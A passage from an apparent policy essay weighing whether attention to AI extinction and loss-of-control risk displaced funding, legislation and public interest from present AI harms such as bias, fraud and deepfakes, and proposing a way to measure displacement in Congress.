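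Concern about extinction first became widespread in 2023, but there is also little sign that it drew money or policy attention away from AI's present harms that year. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

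Online searches show a similar pattern. After controlling for general interest in AI, a large rise in searches for existential risk was associated with somewhat fewer searches for copyright, somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, and no clear change in searches for most related topics. These correlations are weak, and some other event could have affected searches for several topics at once.

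The clearest counterexample from that year is the UK's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions about risks dealt with extreme dangers and the fourth with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments could handle the other problems better. That may be true, but prime ministers attend few summits on AI, and they usually spend less time on subjects they leave to existing bodies. The growth in grants also can't rule out some displacement, because ChatGPT's success helped all AI subjects, and grants might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction.

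### Why public opinion does not settle the matter

A person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a legislature has a limited number of committee hearings, voting days and staff who understand the subject, so time spent on one bill is unavailable for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

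Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters rank an issue low, as they do AI, political elites and institutions largely determine policy. A few senators and lobbyists could therefore change what Congress works on even if public concern about present harms stayed the same.

Present harms seem to have had the advantage in legislation so far. Congress passed the Take It Down Act on nonconsensual intimate images almost unanimously, while every bill on loss of control had stalled by the autumn of 2026. Present harms may sometimes even draw attention away from loss of control, as when officials respond to a warning about it with a law about hacking.

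But attention to AGI could weaken protections against present harms without making anyone less concerned about those harms, so surveys of concern would not detect it. The bipartisan Senate draft of September 2026, for example, would have overridden state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a bill could remove a state's protections against biased hiring software in exchange for federal rules on extreme risks. People who care about present harms therefore have good reason to read the clauses on state law in any AGI bill. Its sponsors could largely remove the conflict by limiting those clauses to the dangers the bill itself regulates.

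Researchers could directly measure whether attention to AGI displaces attention to present AI harms in Congress. They could count hearings, staff and votes on subjects such as discrimination, fraud and children's safety before and after September 2026, when alarm about loss of control spread. If the new hearings on loss of control replaced hearings on cryptocurrency or space policy, they would not have reduced attention to present AI harms. If they replaced hearings on biased lending, the critics would have the evidence of displacement they have lacked since 2023.
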